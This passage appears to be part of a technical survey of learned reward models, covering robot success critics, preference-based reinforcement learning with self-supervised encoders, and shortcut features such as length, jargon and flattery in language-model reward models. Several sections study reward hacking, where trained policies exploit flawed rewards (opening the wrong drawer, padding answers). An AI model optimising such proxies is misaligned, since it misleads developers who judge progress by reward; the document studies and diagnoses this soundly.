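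They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, on pairs from the policy's own attempts, and it reached 93.6%. People or a simulator only had to label each attempt a success or failure. Attempts from 30 starting positions gave about 21,000 training pairs per task, because each frame of a success counts as better than any earlier frame and better than the frame at the same moment of the matching failure. A few dozen judgments per task thus taught the model what it had not learned in pretraining.

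Those labels had to include failures. A model fine-tuned only on successes scored 88.6% overall, but it did 26% worse on pairs that matched a success with a failure. On real robots, using it to choose among the policy's proposed actions worked about as well as using no critic. The critic trained on both successes and failures raised the number of successes out of 50 from 23 to 32 on a stacking task, from 11 to 16 on picking up a toy brick, and from 6 to 8 on placing the brick in a bowl. Average success across 18 simulated tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%, although several tasks got worse.

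### A frozen model as a success check

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* that a vision-language model should be used to answer a yes-or-no question rather than to score progress. Their system asks a frozen GPT-5.5 at most once per attempt whether the robot succeeded.

The model's accuracy can depend strongly on which images it is given. On a faucet-closing task, it was right 42% of the time when given only the current image, and 100% of the time when also given the starting image and a picture of the finished task. In images where the arm was far from where an expert would have left it, the model recognized 20% of the successes and rejected 80% of the failures. It therefore approved one image in five whether or not the task was done, so its judgments gave no information about success. When the arm was near the expert's position, the model was right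 every time. These were diagnostic tests on one simple task.

To get suitable pictures, the researchers fine-tuned a video generator on three to five expert videos per task. At the start of each attempt, the generator produces a video of the robot succeeding from its starting position. A small encoder, trained on the same expert videos, compares the robot's camera images with the last part of the generated video. If no image reaches a cosine similarity of 0.95, the attempt counts as a failure and the model isn't queried. Otherwise the model judges the most similar image.

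The robot earns a reward at every step for similarity to the generated video, and passing the success check adds 10 to the reward at each step. The robot learned slowly with the check alone because early attempts almost never succeeded. The similarity reward alone could give high scores to attempts that copied the expert's arm movement without moving the object. Using a goal picture as the reward's weights has the same weakness, and here one success check per attempt corrects it.

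The full system outperformed Robometer, RoboReward and three other baselines on 12 simulated tasks learned from scratch. But it also had guidance from expert videos, which most of the baselines lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the yes-or-no format. One baseline fine-tuned its dense reward model on the same three to five videos and still did much worse, which suggests that a few successes aren't enough to retrain such a model. Replacing GPT-5.5 with an open model with 8 billion weights made the policies much worse.

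### Optimizing a policy against a visual reward

The tests so far mostly measure how well a reward model judges existing attempts. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against frozen visual rewards and used the simulator to record what the robots then did. In its main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and opening the upper drawer instead counted as a "wrong-object failure".

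The starting policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by choosing the wrong one in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points after training on each reward.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would see steady improvement with all three rewards. The error also carried over to a real robot arm. Wrong-object failures there rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the true signal.

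Robometer's overall accuracy gave no warning either. Its ROC-AUC for successes against all failures was 0.850. The figure is an average over two kinds of failure:

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda\,A_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. That share was about 17%. Robometer scored about 0.91 against the other failures, most of which made little progress, and 0.539 against wrong-object failures, which is close to guessing. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. It had recognized the kind of task without using the word that identified the drawer.

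A reward model doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for training to make that failure more common. If training maximizes reward with a penalty $\beta$ on KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy is

$$\pi(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt and $r(\tau)$ its reward. Under light optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Suppose that every attempt receives the average reward for its kind of outcome and that $\beta$ is 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures shrink from 69% to 47%. The actual policies ended close to this, at about 27% and 25%.

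In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. Before any training, Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. After training, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

The errors were not limited to the large reward models. Luo and colleagues tested LIV's image-text similarity as a reward in a setup that only selects among fixed noise inputs to the policy. Across both tasks, 11 of the 20 training runs with LIV or Robometer made wrong-object failures more common. They did not test TOPReward. Its sensitivity to mismatched instructions is encouraging, but those instructions came from other tasks, which is an easier test than telling apart two drawers in the same cabinet.

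The researchers derived a check from these results that a developer can run before training. It uses 120 to 512 labeled attempts by the starting policy and flags the reward model if wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with. The check correctly predicted the outcome of all nine of their studies, seven of them in advance, though the studies cover only two tasks. It needs at most about a tenth of the 5,040 attempts in one training run, few enough for a person to label from video.

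For a reward model that fails the check, they propose a repair that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its original position, renders the images again and passes them to the same reward model. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looks like one that did nothing. Policies trained this way gained 14.1 points in success on the drawer task, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points. The repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects during training, but the policies it produced kept their advantage on the real arm.

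## Self-supervised encoders in preference-based reinforcement learning for control

The robot encoders described so far learned from videos of people, captioned images or recordings of other robots. An agent also produces plenty of data while it learns, and a reward model can learn features from that data without labels. Researchers have tested this idea mainly in preference-based reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from comparisons of the agent's behavior. They report needing far fewer labels, but some of the best-known reductions come from methods that don't pretrain the reward model.

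### A reward network trained from scratch

Christiano and colleagues established the baseline method, which trains an agent on a reward network's output while continuing to fit the network to people's comparisons of clips of the agent's behavior. The network starts from random weights and is small, with two layers of 64 units for simulated robots and a few convolutional layers for Atari games.

| Task | Comparisons | Source of answers | Result |
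|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | simulator's true reward | nearly matches training on the true reward |
| The same robot tasks | 1,400 | simulator's true reward | slightly better than training on the true reward |
| The same robot tasks | 700 | mostly contractors | usually slightly worse than 700 simulated answers |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | contractors | clear learning on most games, but not past the first level of Qbert |
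| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | the researchers | repeated backflips |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | 1,300 | the researchers | level for much of the time |

The training loop has to keep collecting labels as the agent improves. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward network learned only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

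The robot tasks need few labels partly because their inputs are already good features. The network receives the robot's positions and speeds as numbers, and the true rewards are quadratic functions of them. For a robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 motor commands, a full quadratic has 300 coefficients, fewer than half the 700 comparisons used for training. Atari agents worked from images and used about eight times as many comparisons, although the games are also harder in other ways.

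### Savings that don't come from the reward encoder

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) pretrained the agent's policy before asking anyone for labels. During this stage, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\|s-s^{(k)}\|,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state in its recorded experience. A state at distance 2 from that neighbor earns 0.69, and one at distance 0.5 earns −0.69. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person learns little from comparing two clips of twitching. After exploration, the clips show different behaviors, so each answer provides more information.

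PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can reuse old data. The reward network starts from random weights, and "pre-training" in the paper's title refers to the policy. PEBBLE's label savings come from better questions and more reuse of experience.

*SURF* (2022) gets more training data from the same comparisons by having the reward model label new pairs of clips and keeping only the labels above a confidence threshold, such as 0.95. It also makes altered copies of the clips, but uses no outside data or pretrained encoder. Like the self-ranked pairs that Huang and colleagues used, the model's own labels contain no new information about what the person wants. PEBBLE and SURF therefore don't support the pretraining explanation, even though both reduce the number of labels needed.

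### Training the encoder to predict the next state

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) train the reward encoder without labels before each round of questions. Their method, REED, first appeared in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

1. Encode the current state and action separately and combine them into a vector $z_t$.
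2. Use a linear layer to predict the encoder's vector for the next state.
3. Compress the prediction and the real next state's vector into shorter vectors, $\hat y_{t+1}$ and $y_{t+1}$, and minimize $L=-\cos(\hat y_{t+1},\,y_{t+1})$ while treating $y_{t+1}$ as fixed.
4. Copy the encoder into the reward model, add a linear head and fit the model to the comparisons.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested a contrastive loss, which trains the model to identify the real next state among other states.

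A good prediction of the next state makes some rewards linear. If $u_{t+1}$ is the next state's vector and training makes $Gz_t$ close to it, where $G$ is the linear layer, then any reward that is a weighted sum of the next state's features satisfies

$$r_t=w^\top u_{t+1}\approx (G^\top w)^\top z_t .$$

A linear head on $z_t$ can then compute the reward. The approximation is looser in practice, because the loss compares compressed vectors and ignores their length. Two different movements with the same outcome should still get similar vectors, so a label on one also teaches the model about the other.

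The next-state loss uses far more data than the labels cover. In the smallest experiments, the walker and cheetah agents took 500,000 steps, and a simulated teacher compared five pairs of clips every 20,000 steps until it had compared 50. Those pairs covered at most 5,000 steps, while the next-state loss used everything the agent had recorded up to each update.

Metcalf and colleagues added REED to PEBBLE and scored each run by its normalized return. This is the agent's return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. The table gives averages over ten runs with the cosine loss, state inputs and correct answers.

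| Comparisons | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, REED | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Cheetah, REED | Quadruped, PEBBLE | Quadruped, REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.1 |

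On the walker and cheetah, the advantage is largest with the fewest labels, as expected if the encoder replaces labels. The paper's abstract reports that 50 comparisons with REED match 500 without it on all three tasks, but the table supports this tenfold reduction in labels only for the quadruped. On the walker, the score for 50 comparisons with REED falls between the scores for 200 and 500 without it, a reduction of roughly sevenfold. On the cheetah, it falls between the scores for 100 and 200, a reduction of twofold to fourfold. Scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.28.

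The best result in the abstract, 83% of the true-reward return on the quadruped with 50 labels, comes from the contrastive version. The appendix also gives 0.83 for that version, but the main results table gives 0.31 and lists 0.83, with the same standard deviation, for the rival method MRN. Swapped entries would explain the mismatch.

In the main table, SURF, which uses no representation learning, scored 0.47 on the walker, 0.55 on the cheetah and 0.48 on the quadruped with 50 correct labels. Its gains over PEBBLE were about 40% to 70% as large as REED's. Comparing REED only with plain PEBBLE therefore overstates how much of the possible label saving depends on a better encoder.

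Metcalf and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch, to check that the gains come from the reward and not only from its interaction with the agent. REED's rewards again worked better than the ordinary ones. With more than 200 comparisons, new quadruped agents learned faster on REED's reward than on the true one, which explains the scores above 1. Christiano and colleagues had also seen learned rewards outperform the true reward, and suggested that a learned reward can give credit earlier for behavior that usually leads to success.

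REED helped much less when the agent learned with a different algorithm, PrefPPO, which combines the loop from Christiano and colleagues with a newer policy-gradient method. With 50 correct labels on the cheetah, PrefPPO scored 0.50 without REED and 0.44 or 0.47 with its two versions. On the walker, REED raised the score from 0.51 to 0.58. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to slow learning, which leaves the agent's recorded experience too uniform. If so, an encoder trained on an agent's own data depends on how well that agent explores, and the label savings of REED and PEBBLE partly depend on each other.

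### Robot arms and collapsed features

The same researchers tested REED on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 2,500 to 20,000 comparisons. The cosine loss often failed there with state inputs. This loss reaches its minimum if the encoder gives every state the same vector, a failure called collapse, and Meta-World's states are already very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The contrastive loss avoids collapse because the encoder couldn't pick out the real next state if all the vectors were identical.

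REED also needs a different reward network, which encodes the state and action separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues tested this network without the next-state loss. The table gives normalized returns with correct labels.

| Comparisons | Button press, PEBBLE | Button press, new network only | Button press, REED | Sweep into, PEBBLE | Sweep into, new network only | Sweep into, REED |
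|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that the next-state loss causes the gains and that the new network makes no meaningful difference. This is right for the walker and quadruped, where the network alone scored about the same as PEBBLE or somewhat worse. For the arm, the network alone outperformed full REED in six of the eight settings and matched it in another. The apparent savings from representation learning on the two arm tasks could come entirely from the new network.

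A different prediction task might avoid the collapse. In *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021) pretrained the encoder of an Atari agent on stored play with three tasks: predicting the next state, predicting which action led from one state to the next, and learning which actions reach a given goal state. An encoder that gives every state the same vector can't predict which action was taken.

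The agents then had only 100,000 steps, or about two hours, of play in each game. They performed better when the stored play came from more skilled or more exploratory agents, which supports the concern about uniform experience. The game provided the reward, so pretraining reduced the amount of play needed, not the number of labels.

### States compared with images

Image inputs make the reward much harder to learn. On the walker, PEBBLE scored 0.21 with 50 comparisons when it learned from the robot's hand-designed state, but only 0.11 with 1,000 comparisons when it learned from 50-by-50-pixel images. By this measure, matching the state-based score from images requires more than twenty times as many labels.

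Metcalf and colleagues ran a control on the image tasks, replacing next-state prediction with a loss that trains the encoder to give similar vectors to an image and a randomly altered copy of it. This encoder learns from the agent's images but gets no information about how actions change the scene. The table shows normalized returns on the walker.

| Comparisons | PEBBLE | With altered images | With next-state prediction |
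|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Extra training on unlabeled images explains little of REED's gain at 50 or 100 comparisons and more of it at 1,000. On this task, learning the effects of actions evidently adds something that general image features lack. The gap was smaller on the quadruped, where training on altered images scored 0.68 and next-state prediction scored 0.71 with 500 comparisons. On the cheetah, every method stayed below 0.25, so even a better encoder did not make the reward model work well.

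The altered-image encoder is a rough substitute for a general pretrained one such as CLIP or DINOv2, which is trained on far more images. Metcalf and colleagues didn't test a general encoder, so their experiments can't show whether it would need more or fewer labels than REED. It might need fewer because it is trained before the agent takes its first step and doesn't depend on how the agent explores. But it might need more because it wasn't trained on the effects of this robot's actions and may represent two images of a leg in slightly different positions almost identically.

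### Wrong answers

All of REED's labels came from a simulated teacher that has access to the true reward. The researchers also made the teacher unreliable in several ways. The table gives normalized returns with 50 comparisons, state inputs and the cosine loss. In the bottom row, the teacher chooses randomly but picks the better clip more often.

| Teacher | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, REED | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Cheetah, REED | Quadruped, PEBBLE | Quadruped, REED |
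|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 10% of answers wrong | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Random, favoring the better clip | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

In Metcalf and colleagues' results at 50 comparisons, REED's average gain over PEBBLE was 0.33 with correct answers, 0.21 with 10% wrong answers and 0.24 with random choices. These results suggest that REED helps less when labels contain errors, although they write that it helps most then. The gain shrinks especially on the quadruped. With 500 comparisons, REED raised the quadruped's score from 0.56 to 1.1 when the answers were correct, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 when 10% were wrong.

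People also make systematic mistakes. Christiano and colleagues found that short Qbert clips can be confusing to judge, and that contractors may label inconsistently or concentrate their answers on a narrow part of the agent's behavior. If similar movements share a representation, independent errors about them can partly cancel out, but a shared misunderstanding can't. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. No similar measurement exists for REED, so its label savings with human teachers remain unknown.

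### Fitting only the last layer

The encoder in REED keeps changing as labels arrive. Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), builds its features mainly with self-supervised losses and then infers only the last linear layer from preferences. Summing the features $\phi(s)$ over all the states in an episode gives a vector $\Phi$, and the Bradley–Terry probability becomes

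$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,w^\top(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistent the preferences are. The encoder has to process each episode only once. Testing another weight vector $w$ then takes a few multiplications, so a computer can try a great many vectors and estimate how probable each one is. This is useful with few labels, because the result shows how uncertain the reward still is. If fast and slow episodes never appear in the same comparison, for example, the probable weight vectors will disagree widely about speed. The uncertainty covers only the weights, however, and can't reveal that the encoder lacks a feature.

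People can also help shape the features directly. In SIRL, a 2023 method by Bobu, Liu and colleagues, people judge which behaviors are similar, and the encoder learns to give those behaviors similar vectors. Metcalf and colleagues point out that this requires extra human feedback, which belongs in the label count. The extra feedback may still be worthwhile if many tasks share the encoder. For example, 300 similarity judgments spread over ten tasks add only 30 to each. RAPL, a later method for camera images, also uses human feedback to shape the encoder.

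### Value-aware features and the first success

Li, Zhang and colleagues initialized their reward model with features from ICVF, a pretraining method that learns from recordings which states an agent can reach from a given state. The features are similar for states a few steps apart and dissimilar for states that are hard to reach from one another. This makes them useful for measuring progress on any task.

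The three image tasks each require a robot arm to complete two stages, such as opening a drawer and then taking out a ball, and give a reward only at the end. The recordings show each stage separately and have no reward labels. A reward model learns from the rewards the agent has seen and predicts rewards for the recordings. Until the robot first succeeds, all the rewards it has seen are zero, so a model that predicts zero everywhere fits them perfectly, however good its features are.

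The method gets past this point by adding a bonus for unfamiliar states to the predicted reward of the recordings:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\frac1L\,\|f_\varphi(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\|^2 .$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model, $\bar f$ is a fixed random network with $L$ outputs, and $f_\varphi$ learns to copy $\bar f$ on the states the agent has visited. It copies $\bar f$ poorly on other states, so unvisited parts of the recordings get a high reward and the agent tries to reach them.

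The pretrained features sped up learning on all three tasks when the agents had the bonus. Without it, the agents failed almost everywhere, even with the same features, which shows that good features can't replace the first informative label. On an expert recording of the drawer task, the pretrained version gave rising rewards as the robot approached success, while the randomly initialized version showed no clear trend. The pretrained encoder initialized both the reward model and the bonus network $f_\varphi$, so the experiment doesn't show which of them benefited. The labels were the environment's rewards, not human comparisons.

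### Labels from earlier tasks

Labels collected for other tasks can also reduce the number needed for a new one. In 2022, Hejna and Sadigh proposed meta-training a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks and adapting it to a new task with a few more. A common form of meta-training chooses starting weights $\psi$ that solve

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_i\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is a step size. The chosen weights may perform poorly on every earlier task, provided that one training step on a task's comparisons makes them good at it.

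Pretraining on human comparisons from earlier tasks is a rival explanation for few-label results, because the starting weights already contain information from human judgments. Suppose a developer collects 700 comparisons on each of 100 earlier tasks and needs only 20 for the next one. The new task takes 35 times fewer comparisons than each earlier task, but only after the developer has collected 70,000. The bounds for learning a representation from many tasks predict this kind of saving only if the features useful for the earlier tasks are also useful for the new one.

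Dong, He and colleagues train transformers that adapt to a new task from comparisons in their input. They argue that fitting a separate model to each task's few comparisons would waste what the tasks have in common. One of their training methods also uses the best action for sample states in each earlier task, which is much more information than a preference, but they introduce others that need only comparisons.

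REED's label savings can't come from earlier tasks, because it trains a new encoder for each task on the agent's own unlabeled experience. For a meta-trained reward model, a direct control would be to pretrain the same network on recordings from the earlier tasks without the preference comparisons. If that network needed just as few labels on the new task, the savings would come from the recordings and not from the comparisons.

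## Which feature a small labeled set selects

A reward predictor can fit a small labeled set perfectly and still learn the wrong rule. Suppose a developer labels twenty answers, and the ten good ones are all correct and long while the ten bad ones are all wrong and short. A reward for correctness and a reward for length both fit every label, so which one the predictor learns depends on which property is easier to read from the pretrained features.

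Suppose a linear head is trained on twenty labeled answers in which every correct answer is long and every wrong one is short. The encoder has one feature that is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and another that is 3 for long answers and −3 for short ones. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them in the ratio 1 to 3. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, a long wrong answer scores 1.6 and a short correct answer scores −1.6. If the feature scales were swapped, the same labels would produce a head that scores answers mainly by correctness.

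Counterexamples, such as short correct answers labeled good, can change which feature the head relies on. If training adds a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, about 11% of the labeled answers, or three out of twenty, must be counterexamples before a short correct answer outscores a long wrong one. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, about 2% is enough. If the scales of the two features are swapped, the short correct answer scores higher without any counterexamples.

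### What pretrained encoders choose

According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that image models given two equally predictive features usually represented the one that was easier to decode linearly from the untrained model. Some models relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the labels was linear.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether language pretraining changes such preferences. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They built 20 tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature fit the training labels equally well. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the".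 They trained the models on these tasks, then tested them on sentences where the two features disagreed. They also replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training examples with counterexamples that supported the linguistic feature.

| Words of pretraining | Usual choice without counterexamples | Counterexamples at which the linguistic feature took over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | surface | more than 100 |
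| 10 million or 100 million | surface | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | surface | 10 to 30 |
| 30 billion | linguistic on some tasks, surface on others | 10 or fewer |

The models with little pretraining mostly represented the linguistic features. When the labels were unambiguous, nearly all of them learned the linguistic tasks, except those for two syntactic features, which needed about 100 million words of pretraining. Models learned the features early in pretraining but developed a tendency to use them much later. A reward predictor with few labels needs both the features and that tendency, because an ambiguous labeled set can't teach it which features to use.

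The models' choice also depended on the type of surface cue. Most models often chose capitalization over the linguistic feature, but they ignored sentence length even without counterexamples. Pretrained encoders therefore do not generally prefer length.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that a measurement made before fine-tuning partly predicts which feature a model will use afterward. They measured how easy a feature is to extract by the number of bits needed to transmit its labels to someone who already has the text and the encoder. A feature that a classifier learns quickly takes few bits. They then fine-tuned several language models on 20 sets of about 2,000 sentences. Each set had a wanted feature and a spurious one, and they varied the share of counterexamples from zero to 50%.

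Models needed fewer counterexamples to reach near-perfect accuracy when the wanted feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the wanted feature was the easier one, models could learn it without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use one feature over the other.

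A reward probe trained on unambiguous correctness labels can be over 90% accurate, which shows that the features contain information about correctness. Their result implies that a labeled set in which correct answers are also longer may still produce a reward for length, if length is easier to extract.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the idea to reinforcement learning with GPT-2 on sentiment and toxicity tasks, and found that fine-tuning favored features that were easier to extract. The spurious feature ranged from about five times easier to extract than the intended one to more than five times harder.

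### How the choice depends on the number of labels

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains why a learner's preferred feature can change as labels accumulate. It uses the minimum description length principle, which favors the rule that gives the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to state the rule and to record where it is wrong.

Suppose that stating "longer is better" takes 20 bits and the rule is wrong on 10% of the labels, which adds about 0.47 bits per label. Stating a rule for correctness takes 200 bits, with no exceptions to record. Length then gives the shorter description until there are about 380 labels. If a pretrained encoder already computes most of what correctness requires, so that stating the rule takes only 40 bits, correctness gives the shorter description from about 43 labels. Pretraining saves labels in this example by shortening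 the description of the correctness rule. If length fits every label, as with the twenty answers, it remains the shorter description however many labels of the same kind the developer adds.

The paper reports that this framework accurately predicted how learners behaved on shifted data in several partly synthetic datasets. The bit counts above are only an illustration and don't come from the paper.

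### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model that learns from examples in its prompt faces the same ambiguity, as in the negotiation task, where the word "stubborn" resolved an ambiguity that four labels had left open. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave 16 labeled examples to two versions of GPT-3. Two features both matched the labels. For example, all the positive reviews were about movies and all the negative ones were about restaurants. They then tested the models on 1,200 cases where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

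The original GPT-3 and the version tuned on human feedback to follow instructions both strongly favored sentiment over the topic, length or punctuation of a review. On tasks about the relationship between two texts, the original tended to use shallow features. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, it relied on how many words they shared in 69.5% of the cases where word overlap and meaning gave different answers, compared with 39.2% for the tuned version. Tuning on human feedback before the model saw the labeled examples therefore changed which feature the same kind of examples selected.

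Si and colleagues then replaced eight of the 16 examples with counterexamples. Averaged over all tasks, the instruction-tuned model's agreement with the less natural feature rose from 30.5% to only 51.6%. Adding a one-sentence explanation to each of the original examples raised agreement to 64.3%. Kwon and colleagues likewise found, with negotiation styles, that explanations mattered more than the choice of examples. Counterexamples and explanations worked best when the model already leaned toward the intended feature or had no strong preference. So a few examples in a prompt have limited power to overturn a strong preference, even when half of them contradict it.

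### Length in reward models

Large sets of real preference labels can contain the same ambiguity. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B reward models on three datasets. They also trained versions on balanced data, in which the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, by similar margins. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between its scores and answer length.

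| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 human choices | 61.5 | 0.72 | 52.6 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 100,000 pairs ranked by votes | 70.0 | 0.55 | 61.9 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 40,000 synthetic preferences | 80.0 | 0.67 | 73.1 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length and left accuracy close to chance, which suggests that the reward model had learned mostly to prefer longer answers. Part of the drop may have occurred because the held-out pairs also favor longer answers, as the original data do. In that case, a model that ignores length would lose accuracy even if it judged everything else equally well. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, so the model may have found length useful for reasons that the balancing didn't address. A form of data augmentation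 worked better, cutting the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy on any dataset.

Reinforcement learning then exploited the preference for length. On WebGPT, answers grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in predicted reward came from improvements among answers of similar length. On Stack Exchange, that share was 53%. Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, these policies beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, and policies trained on the learned reward did so in 58%. Language models judged those comparisons and may favor long answers, so the result doesn't prove the learned reward was worthless. But by this test, a reward learned from 19,600 human choices was hardly better than a formula that used no labels.

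Model size affects how strongly a model's reward depends on length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimization to train language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts. They regressed each model's implicit reward on the length of its summaries. Length explained much more of the variation in reward for the smallest model than for the two larger ones.

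It also explained more when the training kept the policy closer to its starting point. Differences in pretraining can't account for that second comparison, because it uses the same pretrained model with different limits on how far it can move. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that any limit on capacity pushes a model toward simpler features. However, they measured the implicit rewards of trained policies, and the comparison by Razin and colleagues suggests that the result may not apply to reward models with a separate head.

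### Small imbalances and strong preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five surface cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to add it, then rewrote them again to remove it. Comparing two rewritten versions keeps differences between text a language model has edited and text it hasn't from distorting the test. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

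Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights, trained on the same large preference dataset, disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on about 15% of those that tested list formatting. On average, the presence of a cue had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and 0.36 with the reward models' choices.

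Small differences in the training labels may explain why the reward models learned a much stronger preference for jargon than the people in the test had. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when just one answer had it. Jargon may go along with good answers in the training data for other reasons, such as expertise. A weakly predictive cue can still dominate where the better evidence is harder for the encoder to extract.

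### Reward models that ignore the image

A reward model for answers about images should use the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight vision-language model with a linear head on each of three preference datasets, then repeated the training and testing without images.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
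|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images from both stages lowered scores by an average of 1.2 points. The answer text alone was almost enough to predict the labels, so training did not force the reward models to compare an answer with its image. In POVID, for instance, the rejected answers are standard answers with added false details that are often irrelevant to the question. A reward model can learn to reject irrelevant details without checking whether they are true.

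These cues didn't transfer. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on each reward model's own dataset to 68.1% on the other two. The accuracy of the model trained on POVID fell from 100% to as low as 47.8%, which is below chance. On other datasets, the reward models' accuracy averaged 39.5 points lower on pairs that the text-only version got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of this gap would exist without any shortcut, because pairs that are hard for one model are often hard for another.

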